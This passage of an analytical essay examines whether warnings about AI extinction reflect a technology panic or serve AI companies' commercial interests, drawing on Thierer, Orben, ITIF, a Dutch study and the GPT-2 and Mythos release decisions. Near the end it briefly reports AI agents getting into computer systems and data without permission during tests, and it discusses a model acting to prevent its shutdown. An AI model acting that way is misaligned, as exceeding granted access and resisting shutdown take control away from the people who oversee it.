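Age is one explanation for these panics. Adults tend to distrust what they did not grow up with, especially when their children use it, and the sociologist David Finkelhor calls the result "juvenoia." Nostalgia makes it worse, because people remember the past as better than it was. David Hume complained in 1752 about the habit of blaming the present and admiring the past. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* offers some evidence that unfamiliarity matters, reporting that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. But unfamiliarity does little to explain Geoffrey Hinton's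 fears about AI, since he spent his career developing it.

News organizations have an incentive to print alarming stories because bad news attracts more readers' attention than good news. Interest groups have a similar incentive. Thierer gives the example of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. He praises its work but notes that its income grows with the threats it identifies. For years the center repeated that online child pornography was a $20 billion business, but it could not produce evidence for the figure. Companies can have this incentive too. During the MySpace scare, some sellers of age-verification software lobbied for laws that would have required websites to use it.

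Thierer describes the resulting alliances with the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers." Both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans sent them customers. On this account, sincere believers and profiteers would be allies in warning about AI.

The other two causes are about how people see each other. Thierer thinks intellectuals look down on whatever the public enjoys. He also cites the "third-person effect," which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described in 1983: people expect a persuasive message to influence others more than themselves. Later researchers found that this effect helps explain support for censoring rap lyrics, television violence and pornography. It may also explain part of the fear that AI-written propaganda will fool voters. It can't explain much of the fear of extinction,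 because the people who warn of extinction think it would kill them too.

These causes reinforce one another in what Thierer calls a fear cycle. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson drew the cycle for video games as a wheel. Some researchers publish alarming results, reporters choose the worst of them, and politicians promise to act. Funding agencies then pay for more research on the supposed problem, and grants to show that nothing is wrong are harder to get. The cycle can continue without anyone lying. Thierer suspected in 2013 that the cycles were getting shorter because each new gadget replaced the last one in the news.

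This convincingly explains why people exaggerate, but reporters also cover real epidemics and charities raise money to fight real diseases.

### Orben's Sisyphean cycle

Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, asked why research never seems to settle these arguments. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), she named the pattern after Sisyphus, the figure in Greek myth who had to roll a boulder uphill forever. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the cycle in four stages.

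In the first, which Orben calls panic creation, people come to see a new technology as the main cause of some worrying change in society, and the worry becomes a moral one. Politicians then respond by paying scientists to find out whether the technology is harmful, which Orben calls political outsourcing. The scientists have to start over each time because they have no general theory of how media affect people. Research on radio is little help with television, and research on television is little help with phones. Before they reach an answer, another technology arrives and the public starts worrying about that.

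The research on teenagers and social media, still unsettled more than a decade after smartphones became common, fits this description.

Orben holds psychologists partly responsible. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes her warning that the field could become "an accomplice to a never-ending Sisyphean cycle of technology panics."

Orben and Thierer reach very different conclusions, though people who cite them together often miss this. Thierer wants governments to hold back while people adapt, while Orben complains that slow research delays the policies needed to make technologies benefit society. If she is right, the cycle is a reason to find answers faster, and it does not show that the fears are false. Her cycle also describes worries about how media affect their users, especially children. Psychologists can study those effects once enough people are using the product, but nobody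 can study extinction that way.

### Two think tanks on the AI panic

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose stated mission is to promote policies that speed up innovation, was interested in technology panics well before ChatGPT. In its 2020 podcast episode *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben*, the hosts and Orben discussed why generations of "fear mongers" had blamed new inventions for society's troubles.

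In May 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation applied the idea to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other material. ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* announced the center's report, by Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro. They divided a panic into four stages:

| Stage | What happens, according to ITIF |
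|---|---|
| Trusting beginnings | Only inventors and specialists know the technology, until "doomsayers" notice it |
| Rising panic | Fears spread to the media and to politicians, and end at the "height of hysteria" |
| Deflating fears | The public takes up the technology and many of the fears fail to come true |
| Moving on | People ridicule the old fears, and the alarmists turn to something newer |

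Grady and Castro based the pattern on reactions to printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures. They found the same four influences in each case: elitism, industries with something to lose, anti-technology crusaders and the news media. They placed generative AI near the top of the second stage and advised lawmakers not to pass new rules aimed at it until the last stage.

A government that followed that advice would regulate only the technologies that had turned out not to need it. The last stage is by definition when people have stopped taking the fears seriously, and fear of a technology that really was dangerous might never reach that stage. The timing has also not matched the model's prediction. By September 2026 people had been using chatbots routinely for years, yet warnings about extinction were getting more attention.

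A year after the ITIF report, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, traced how the alarm grew. Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communications researcher, and Taylor Barkley directs public policy at the Abundance Institute. Their account starts in June 2022, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that one of the company's language models was sentient. For some months afterward, journalists wrote mostly about copyright and student cheating.

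The turning point, in their account, came in February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that companies normally fix a software bug and apologize to the customer, but that this one had become the subject of one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. The open letters followed that spring, and in June the cover of Time read "THE END OF HUMANITY."

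According to Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, writers show signs of panic when they use religious language about godlike machines and the end times, keep referring to films such as *The Terminator*, or call for sweeping controls and ignore the downsides. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in Time that governments should be prepared to bomb a data center that broke an international ban. They also cite Michael Cuenco, an editor at American Affairs, who called for an indefinite ban on AI and named it after a holy war against computers in the *Dune* novels.

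Some of these signs are better than others. It is fair to criticize someone who proposes air strikes without discussing the consequences. But apocalyptic language is a poor test, since anyone who sincerely predicted the end of humanity would find it hard to avoid. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also chose their examples for being extreme, so the collection cannot show how common such writing was. They write that algorithmic systems can pose real threats, that many critics argue levelheadedly, and that calling a reaction a technopanic does not mean the technology is harmless.

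Others who describe fear of AI as a panic still want governments to act now. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026) rejects the moral panic about AI in jobs and education but proposes a new framework for governing the technology.

Politicians and executives have been less careful. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump dismissed the warnings. They reached more people than any think tank could, but their opinions add little to the evidence. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train frontier AI, and would lose sales if governments slowed that training. A president who accepted the warnings would come under pressure to act on them.

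### What overreaction would cost

People who make the panic argument think false alarms are harmful as well as wrong, and Thierer describes four kinds of harm. Panics make people suspicious of one another, as when fear of predators made it awkward for men to be near children. They teach the public to ignore warnings, including the ones that turn out to be true. They draw attention from more serious risks, and they encourage governments to control what people may say and build.

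Thierer's broader objection is to the precautionary principle, which holds that the law should keep an innovation off the market until its developers prove that it will do no harm. The journalist Ronald Bailey summarized the principle as "anything new is guilty until proven innocent." No developer can prove that a product will never hurt anyone, so a strict version would stop nearly everything. The lost benefits are also easy to overlook, because a patient harmed by a new drug can be identified, but nobody knows who would have benefited from one that never arrived.

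Weiss-Blatt and colleagues expect frightened lawmakers to pass AI rules that "could chill or cancel beneficial innovation." They think talk of extinction is probably also distorting research funding and companies' priorities. ITIF, a pro-innovation think tank, warned against a race to regulate AI first and said that speculation was drawing attention from deepfakes, new cybersecurity threats and disputes over intellectual property. Seymour, who otherwise has little in common with ITIF, makes a similar complaint about neglected harms.

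Thierer recommends resilience over precaution. Under this approach, people would experiment, see what goes wrong, and correct it with education, better tools and new habits. This has worked tolerably well for many technologies, including much of the internet, but it depends on surviving the first mistakes, and people who warn of extinction think that with AI we might not. This disagreement is about the technology itself, so we cannot settle it by looking at the history of panics.

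### Did ChatGPT cause a panic in the Netherlands?

Nearly all of this writing assumes that a panic about AI took place. Dubèl and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam set out to observe one as it developed. Based on the theory of moral panics, they predicted that Dutch newspapers would write more and more about ChatGPT during 2023, that the coverage would turn negative, and that readers' views would follow.

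The researchers collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT between January and October 2023, from 17 outlets, counting print and online editions separately. A language model labeled each sentence about ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive, and its labels agreed well with a human reader's on a sample of 100 sentences. The researchers also questioned a panel of Dutch adults in four rounds over the same months. After quality checks, they had 1,212 people in the first round and 750 in the last. To connect the two sets of data, they combined what each person said they usually read with what those outlets had published in the four weeks before each round.

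Awareness of ChatGPT spread quickly, from 56 percent of people in January and February to 88 percent by the autumn. News coverage seems to have helped. Among people who had not yet heard of ChatGPT, the researchers' model predicted that 54 percent of those with high exposure to the coverage would learn of it by the next survey round, compared with 45 percent of those with low exposure.

The rest of the predictions failed. The number of articles rose at first and then fell. The share of negative sentences went down and the share of neutral ones went up, while the overall balance of positive and negative stayed about the same. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT would make society worse) to 7 (it would make society better), the average answer was slightly pessimistic throughout, at 3.58 in January, 3.32 in March and April, and 3.59 in October. The tone of the news people read had no detectable effect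 on their opinions.

Dubèl and colleagues offer three explanations. ChatGPT may differ from earlier technologies because it threatens skilled workers' jobs, whereas panics usually concern children and other vulnerable people. Journalists and governments may have learned to deal with new technology more calmly. Or the panic may not have started by October 2023, when few children were using chatbots.

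The findings cover one country, one product and ten months, and the participants came from an online panel whose members may be unusually comfortable with technology. The researchers asked whether ChatGPT would make society better or worse, but someone could expect it to help and still fear a much more powerful successor. The researchers also did not try to measure whether people's concern was out of proportion to the danger, which is the part of the definition that matters most here.

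Even so, the study is a problem for the panic argument. ITIF said in the middle of those ten months that hysteria was near its height. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues had picked out striking examples, but Dubèl and colleagues counted ordinary news coverage and found no hysteria. American newspapers may have been more alarmist than Dutch ones. But if there was no mass panic in the Netherlands, new technologies set off panics less reliably than the first premise suggests, and contagious public fear is a less likely explanation for specialists' worries.

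### AI as normal technology

Some researchers doubt the most dramatic forecasts about AI without calling anyone's concern a panic. The best-known version of their view is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, but not the picture of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species. The title misled some readers, so Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that normal does not mean mundane or predictable.

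The computer scientist Morris (2026), in *VET*, treats "AI Normalcy" as a separate position from "AI Denial," "AI Hype" and "AI Doom." The distinction is useful because people can dismiss the warnings for quite different reasons. Some think AI hardly works, and others think it works so well that slowing it down would be foolish.

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organization called STABL with Rishi Bommasani and restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organizations will change more slowly than the models, and that this will set the pace at which AI transforms society. They think that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics ignore these bottlenecks, and that these critics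 concentrate on slowing the technology because they too assume nothing else could restrain it.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast may say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A skeptic may answer that discovering drugs was never the slow part, because clinical trials take years however a drug is discovered. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the skeptic about the trials, but they also want to ask how to make testing faster without making it less safe.

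Their advice also differs from ITIF's, which is for governments to wait for the fuss to die down. They want serious reform of institutions and a broad set of defenses against AI's risks, beyond making the models themselves behave well. Like Thierer, they favor resilience, but he sees it mainly as an alternative to regulation, while they consider it the most neglected part of the work needed.

Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the scenario behind many of the extinction warnings, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation of models builds a stronger one. They see a widening gap between tasks with answers a computer can check, where models have improved very fast, and open-ended work, where progress has been slower. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They plan to repeat the test regularly as the models improve.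 If reviewers start to accept the papers, Kapoor and colleagues will have to revise their estimate of how fast AI can advance. They could still be right that hospitals, courts and governments will take much longer to change, but the risk of extinction also depends on whether a hostile system would need to wait for those institutions.

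## The case that warnings serve AI companies' commercial interests

Companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell. Cigarette makers, for example, spent decades disputing that smoking caused cancer. AI executives have done nearly the opposite, and the panic argument doesn't explain why. Reporters, politicians and parents may alarm one another, but the head of an AI company would normally want to calm them. Supporters of the marketing argument answer that fear of AI is good for business.

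Critics on both the left and the right make this argument. Seymour made it in the socialist magazine Jacobin, and the conservative site Townhall made it in *An AI Researcher Predicts a Jobless Future and Total Welfare Dependence* (2026), which told readers that dystopia "helps sell the product." The researcher was Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and had predicted that almost everyone would become permanently unemployable. Lin had also said that people should be angry at everyone developing AI and that research should slow to a quarter of its current pace, which would be an odd request if the aim were to sell AI.

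### Three versions of the argument

Critics who think warnings help sell AI disagree about whether anyone intends that effect. Some suggest that companies invent the danger or knowingly exaggerate it. Others think the warnings are sincere but that companies emphasize them more because doing so is profitable. A third group says the warnings work as advertising whatever the speaker intends.

Few writers accuse the companies of plain deception. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026) comes close in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, presenting stories about rogue AI agents as a way to get press and impress investors. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the warnings "doom trolling." He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers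 exist. Newport argues that if the companies believe their products could wreck the economy or kill everyone, they must stop building them at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

That leaves out a third possibility, which the companies themselves claim. Someone may believe that AI is dangerous, that others will build it regardless, and that it is better for careful people to build it first. Seymour describes this reasoning in Jacobin and finds it self-serving. It may be, but people can sincerely believe self-serving things. To prove deception, critics would need evidence of what executives say in private, such as emails that treat the danger as a joke. Former employees would be well placed to expose a hoax, yet Coxon left Anthropic insisting that his colleagues meant their warnings.

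Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the best account of how sincere people might come to exaggerate. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, he writes that he has seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI and receive attention or praise, which encouraged them to say something more alarming. After a few rounds, they also felt obliged to stay consistent with what they had already said.

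If Ng is right, people's warnings should become more extreme over time, especially where the rewards are large. Many warnings have become more extreme since 2019, but models have also become more capable, which might have made an honest person more worried. A better test would compare people who saw the same evidence but were rewarded differently for speaking, such as a company's public spokespeople and its engineers.

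Ng also lists direct incentives. A frightening technology interests investors, because if it can destroy the world "it has to be worth a lot!" Fearmongering is a cheap way to get people talking about a company, and it lets the company present itself as the savior whose own product is safe. Some people may hope to sell services that help AI developers comply with new safety laws, and large companies may want rules that burden their competitors. Unlike most people who make this argument, Ng warns against applying it to individuals. He thinks any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and prefers to argue about what a policy would do. He also discloses a bias, since he strongly supports open-source AI, which strict safety laws might restrict.

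Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues that the most valuable companies in history have to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, or investors would have nothing to show for their money. AI is extremely expensive to build, its business model is still speculative, and the investment pays off only if people use it throughout their work and private lives. They will do that only if they think the technology is good enough, and few things suggest power as strongly as the ability to "kill us all." This argument doesn't depend on anyone exaggerating.

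Seymour similarly grants that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who uses it for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. A critic who accepts a company's boasts about its product and then condemns the product for being so powerful repeats those boasts. Seymour thinks extinction warnings do this by misusing the word "goal." Engineers may say that a model has a goal because the word helps them predict its behavior. In his view, a language model has no more of an inner goal than a thermostat does, but the warnings treat the goal as a real cause that could lead the model to protect itself and seize resources.

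Seymour may be right about the inner life of language models, but the danger doesn't depend on it. A thermostat heats a room without wanting to. A model that reliably acted to prevent people from shutting it down would be a problem whether or not anyone called that behavior a goal.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to critics who describe the warnings as a scheme to raise share prices. His evidence that the speakers are sincere weakens the charge of deception, but Serazio and Seymour can accept all of it because their argument doesn't depend on what the speakers intend. They are making a claim about listeners, so they need to show that listeners respond to talk of extinction by buying AI or investing in it.

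### Does fear sell AI?

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists questions on which people in the field disagree, including whether AI companies benefit from attention to existential risk. Critics have suggested at least five ways they might benefit, each of which implies testable predictions.

| Mechanism | Steps | What we should see if it works |
|---|---|---|
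| Danger implies capability | A company says its model could kill people. Listeners infer that the model must be very capable, and so must also be good at ordinary work. They buy it. | People who read a warning rate the model as more capable and will pay more for it |
| Unlimited market | A technology that could end civilization could also do any job. Its market is the whole economy, so almost any price for the company looks cheap. | Warnings appear in pitches to investors, who give the danger as a reason to invest |
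| Free coverage | Alarming claims attract reporters and readers. The company becomes famous without paying for advertisements, and fame brings customers. | Warnings get more attention than good news, and sales rise afterward |
| Trust through admission | A company admits a fault in its product. This makes it look honest, so people believe its other claims, including that it is the safest company. | Companies pair warnings with remedies, and people trust them more afterward |
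| Fear of missing out | Investors hear that AI will take over the economy. They fear being left behind, and buy shares as insurance. | Money flows into AI companies after warnings |

The idea that danger implies capability predates the debate about AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes Merchant's remark from 2023 that a company whose product is "fearsome power" need not worry about frightening customers away. It also cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who argued that people who said the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to swing elections were, in effect, telling advertisers that Facebook could change minds. The Irish Times (2024) adds that Facebook's share price fell after the scandal in 2018 but recovered within a year, and that the company was later worth twice as much.

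The recovery shows that advertisers were willing to overlook a scandal, but it is weak evidence that the scandal attracted them, since Facebook's revenue was growing quickly anyway. Facebook also did not promote the idea. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at first called it crazy to think that false stories on the site had influenced the 2016 election.

Researchers could test this mechanism fairly easily by describing the same AI model to two groups, telling only one that its makers consider it dangerous, and asking everyone how capable they think it is and what they would pay to use it. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for AI.

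Experiments on other products suggest that warnings can make them more appealing. In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found that warning labels made people more interested in watching violent television programs. In 2013 Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope reported that a health warning in a cigarette advertisement reduced orders when smokers expected to receive the cigarettes soon, but increased them when delivery was months away. They thought that the warning made the advertiser seem more trustworthy, and that the danger mattered less to smokers when delivery was far off. These results make it more plausible that warnings about AI serve the companies' commercial interests. But smokers and television viewers choose a familiar risk for themselves, whereas the extinction risk described in AI warnings extends to people who never used the product.

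A powerful product also isn't necessarily attractive. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) compares the industry to a company selling a "Cursed Microwave," which cooks food perfectly, leaves its owner unable to work again, and might do something even worse. Serazio's own research gives Smith some support. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he mentions show AI organizing a book club, writing a child's fan letter and helping with a eulogy. If danger appealed to ordinary customers, we would expect companies to use it in their paid advertising.

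Investors may react differently from people choosing a chatbot. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* treats Amodei's January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" as a pitch deck, the slides a company uses to raise money. Amodei described five kinds of risk, including rogue AI systems, weapons of mass destruction and extreme concentration of wealth. According to the magazine, investors who are warned that AI is the most consequential technology in history also learn that it is worth owning, and talk of Chinese competition makes investing in an American company feel patriotic. Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after the essay appeared.

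Companies rarely arrange a sale of that size in 17 days, so investors had probably begun negotiating before they could read the essay. The magazine doesn't accuse Amodei of cynicism, and describes a race in which any single company would lose too much by dropping out. It also doesn't explain how a warning about extinction helps the pitch to investors. Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs already implies an enormous market, so an investor who believed it would have reason to buy. Also believing that AI might kill everyone would give that investor a reason to hesitate.

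The claim that warnings bring AI companies free coverage has better evidence, at least for its first step, which is that warnings attract attention. In February 2026 the investor Michael Bloch posted an optimistic 4,000-word article about AI on X. It received 1.1 million views, but The Star's *Time to deflate the artificial intelligence doom bubble* (2026) reported that this was a fraction of what pessimistic posts had attracted. The comparison covers a few posts, and their writers' fame may explain some of the gap. Still, it agrees with what Thierer and others have said about the appeal of bad news. Critics have done less to show that the attention leads to sales. Coverage of Coxon's resignation made Anthropic's name familiar to many people who had never used Claude, but they learned of it as a company whose own researcher thought it was gambling with their lives.

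In The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argues that companies gain trust by admitting faults. She cites studies going back to the 1940s in which speakers were more persuasive to educated or skeptical audiences when they acknowledged weaknesses in their own case. She notes that Altman, while still in his 20s, told a reporter about the privacy risks of his first start-up's product. AI companies now often offer solutions along with their warnings. In April 2026, for instance, OpenAI published a 13-page plan that proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on robots to deal with lost jobs.

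Research on persuasion supports Olson, provided that speakers answer the objections they raise. Daniel O'Keefe reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that raising an objection generally made speakers more persuasive if they answered it and less persuasive if they did not, although advertisements were a partial exception. A warning that comes with a remedy meets this condition, but Hubinger's does not, because he said that Anthropic was trying to prevent AI from killing everyone and had not yet solved the problem.

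### Bourne on doom and market bubbles

*AI hype, promotional culture, and affective capitalism* (Bourne, 2024) gives the most detailed account of fear of missing out. Clea Bourne, who studies promotional industries at Goldsmiths, University of London, points out that very low interest rates had for years encouraged investors to put money into risky young technology companies. Rates began to rise in 2021, which made other investments more attractive, and by early 2023 venture capital funding for AI had fallen steeply from its 2020 peak.

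According to Bourne, the industry then changed its message from excitement to fear and published the pause letter and the extinction statement. In the following weeks, rising technology shares added more than $4 trillion to the value of the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies. Bourne concludes that "doomsday hype" inflates bubbles because investors fear missing out or losing their jobs to AI. She quotes a market analyst who said that "owning the damn robots" is the only protection if AI is going to take over all jobs and the world.

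Bourne is right that fear can make people buy, but her account of 2023 has problems. Two nonprofits published the statements, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the first. ChatGPT's popularity was also attracting investors that spring, and Nvidia forecast unexpectedly high sales six days before the extinction statement. We can't tell from the sequence of events alone which of these moved the market.

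The analyst's advice also works only for some warnings. Shares in AI companies could protect a worker who loses a job to AI, because the shares should rise in value as AI replaces labor, but they offer no protection against extinction. Fear of missing out could therefore make warnings about jobs profitable, while warnings about extinction give investors little reason to buy.

### An "inverted" moral panic

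Some critics combine the marketing argument with the panic argument. In November 2026, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* argued that AI companies are largely responsible for a moral panic about their own products. The paper is by Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher who works on the technology's environmental effects, and Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University.

In a typical moral panic, outside authorities condemn an unpopular group, but Luccioni and LaCroix think the panic over AI is "inverted." Its main promoters are the executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that make AI, and its target is an imaginary, far more capable version of commercial software. The companies warn that this software threatens humanity while asking for capital, subsidized energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build it before China does.

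Luccioni and LaCroix think warnings can serve AI companies' commercial interests because the term "AI" is vague. It covers chatbots, small programs that predict the weather and superintelligent machines that do not exist. A warning about superintelligent machines can therefore make chatbots seem more impressive. Protesters who oppose "AI" in general may also help the companies by treating many different products as one unstoppable force.

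They also identify a benefit unrelated to sales. A company that can blame its software's independence may escape some of the responsibility that other manufacturers bear. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, gained access to data on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Luccioni and LaCroix object to calling the agents "rogue" because this presents a failure of corporate security as an unpredictable quirk of the machine. But even if the company is responsible for the failure, the software may still be dangerous.

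Luccioni and LaCroix's claim about who promotes the alarm is too strong, because it leaves out the many academics who signed the extinction statement. Their theory is also hard to disprove. If the companies gain power from their own promises, their own warnings and the protests against them, almost any public reaction to AI would fit. Calling the alarm a panic also requires Luccioni and LaCroix to treat the extinction scenarios as speculative, which people who take those scenarios seriously dispute.

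Luccioni and LaCroix, like Seymour, think that talk of extinction distracts people from existing harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this part of the theory in survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about the immediate harms of AI. This counts against the idea that the public can only worry about one thing at a time. However, the experiments did not measure how politicians and newspapers use their limited time and space.

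Some of the industry's harshest opponents also dislike the marketing argument. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, are alarmed by the alliance they see between technology companies and the far right, and by AI's effect on jobs. They think critics who call everything hype, or call doom talk advertising, fail to understand what AI is already doing.

### GPT-2, 2019

Critics often cite two occasions when a company withheld a model and gave its dangers as the reason. In the earlier case, on February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. It warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing, but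 it did not mention extinction.

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code. It released a technical paper and a smaller version, about 8 percent of the full size according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI reported that even on familiar subjects the model produced a reasonable sample only about half the time, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. The company called its decision to withhold the model an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing.

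Press coverage left out much of that caution. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release," a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, responded to academics who suspected that OpenAI wanted the publicity. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he presented a case for releasing the model but said he was not ready to claim he knew the right answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had criticized Rimm's study in 1995, criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

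OpenAI gained attention from GPT-2, and its announcement of the model ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Within months the company was testifying before Congress about synthetic media, and in July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. Nobody has shown that this attention influenced Microsoft. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so the publicity could help it find staff and investors but not sell subscriptions.

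OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November. Its research partners found reasons for concern. In a test by researchers at Cornell University, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from The New York Times, although a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Other researchers trained the model further so that it wrote propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. But when OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the half-sized version that was already public.

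The likely reason for the lack of misuse is that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth the trouble. OpenAI's caution probably doesn't explain it, because by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and a determined propagandist could have done the same. OpenAI had also said that misuse would become more likely as such systems became more reliable, and this part of the warning proved much more accurate. AI-written spam and fake articles became common after later models made them convincing and cheap to produce. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an estimate that AI now writes, or helps to write, 35 percent of new websites, though many are presumably harmless.

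The warning was therefore exaggerated for GPT-2 but largely right about its successors. It would have been a strange marketing campaign, since OpenAI spent nine months collecting and publishing evidence that made its model look less dangerous. A skeptic can reply that far fewer people read the follow-up reports than the original headlines.

### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities". According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company published a 244-page document about the model, its first such document for a model it was not selling.

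The main concern was cybersecurity. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reported that in a few weeks Anthropic had used Mythos to find thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. Anthropic gave a group of companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, access to Mythos so they could look for flaws in their own software, an arrangement it called Project Glasswing.

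Anthropic gained much publicity and closer relations with some of the world's largest companies while it was preparing for its IPO. At the end of April, Axios published a list of six facts about AI, promising "No hyperbole." One was that a new model was so powerful that its maker would not release it. Anthropic had withheld the model, but the judgment that it was too powerful to release was the company's own.

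Withholding Mythos also cost Anthropic money. The company gave up sales to the public for a time, promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value and may have turned some partners into paying customers.

Sam Altman accused his rival Anthropic of "fear-based marketing." He compared the company to someone who announces that they have built a bomb and then offers to sell people a shelter for $100 million, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Anthropic had promised to give away $100 million in credits, not charge that amount. Altman also said that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. Critics had been accusing Altman himself of fear-based marketing since 2023.

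Outsiders could check the warning about Mythos more easily than the one about GPT-2, because the people who maintain a program can confirm whether a reported flaw exists, whereas nobody could inspect a disinformation campaign that had not happened. Olson called Anthropic's evidence unsettling but noted that outsiders could not examine the model. The total of several thousand flaws came from the company, and finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack. The warning became more credible that summer, when models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into real computer systems without permission. This happened during the companies' own tests, however, so the incidents are better evidence of what such models can do than of how criminals would use them.

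On June 9, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 had safeguards to prevent ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic gave a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies a separate model, Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed.

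Skeptics can see this as a repeat of GPT-2, with the danger fading once the company had something to sell. But OpenAI eventually released the full model, whereas Anthropic kept the less restricted version of its model from the public. The delay also gave Glasswing's members time to repair their software. It is harder to explain why Anthropic's position changed so quickly. In April it considered no existing safeguards sufficient, and less than three months later it was relying on safeguards to protect the public. Either it had improved them very quickly or it had become willing to accept more risk, and which is true depends on how well they withstood attempts to get around them. The release did produce a clear example of free coverage when Axios explained the importance of Fable 5 by reminding readers that Anthropic had recently thought such a model too disruptive to release.

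## The case that the warnings are sincere and justified

More than fifty years before the oldest of today's leading AI companies was founded, people were already warning that machines might take control, so the companies did not invent this fear to sell their products.

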